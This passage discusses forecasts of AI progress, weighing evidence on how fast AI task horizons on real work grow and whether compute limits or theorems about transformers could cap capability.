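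Naam and the fast forecasters disagree mainly about the growth rate. A hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work amounts to fewer than seven doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the current benchmark level in two years. The size of the gap therefore matters less than Naam's evidence that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October 2026. But that evidence covers only five months at one company, and staff may give a model harder tasks as it improves.

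People who forecast rapid AI progress don't need capability to be unbounded. In the discussion of the list-sorting parable, one commenter described their position as a bet that models will scale far enough to start fixing their own remaining flaws and help with further scaling. A theorem about problems that grow without limit cannot refute that bet. Refuting it would take evidence that the ability to do AI research requires more computation than companies can afford, and nobody has worked out how much it requires.

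Some forecasters who expect slow progress think AI may match a very able person and then stall, because going much further would take more computing power than anyone can supply, whatever the design. This is possible, but it is a guess about how much computing power would be needed, and none of the theorems about transformers establishes that amount.
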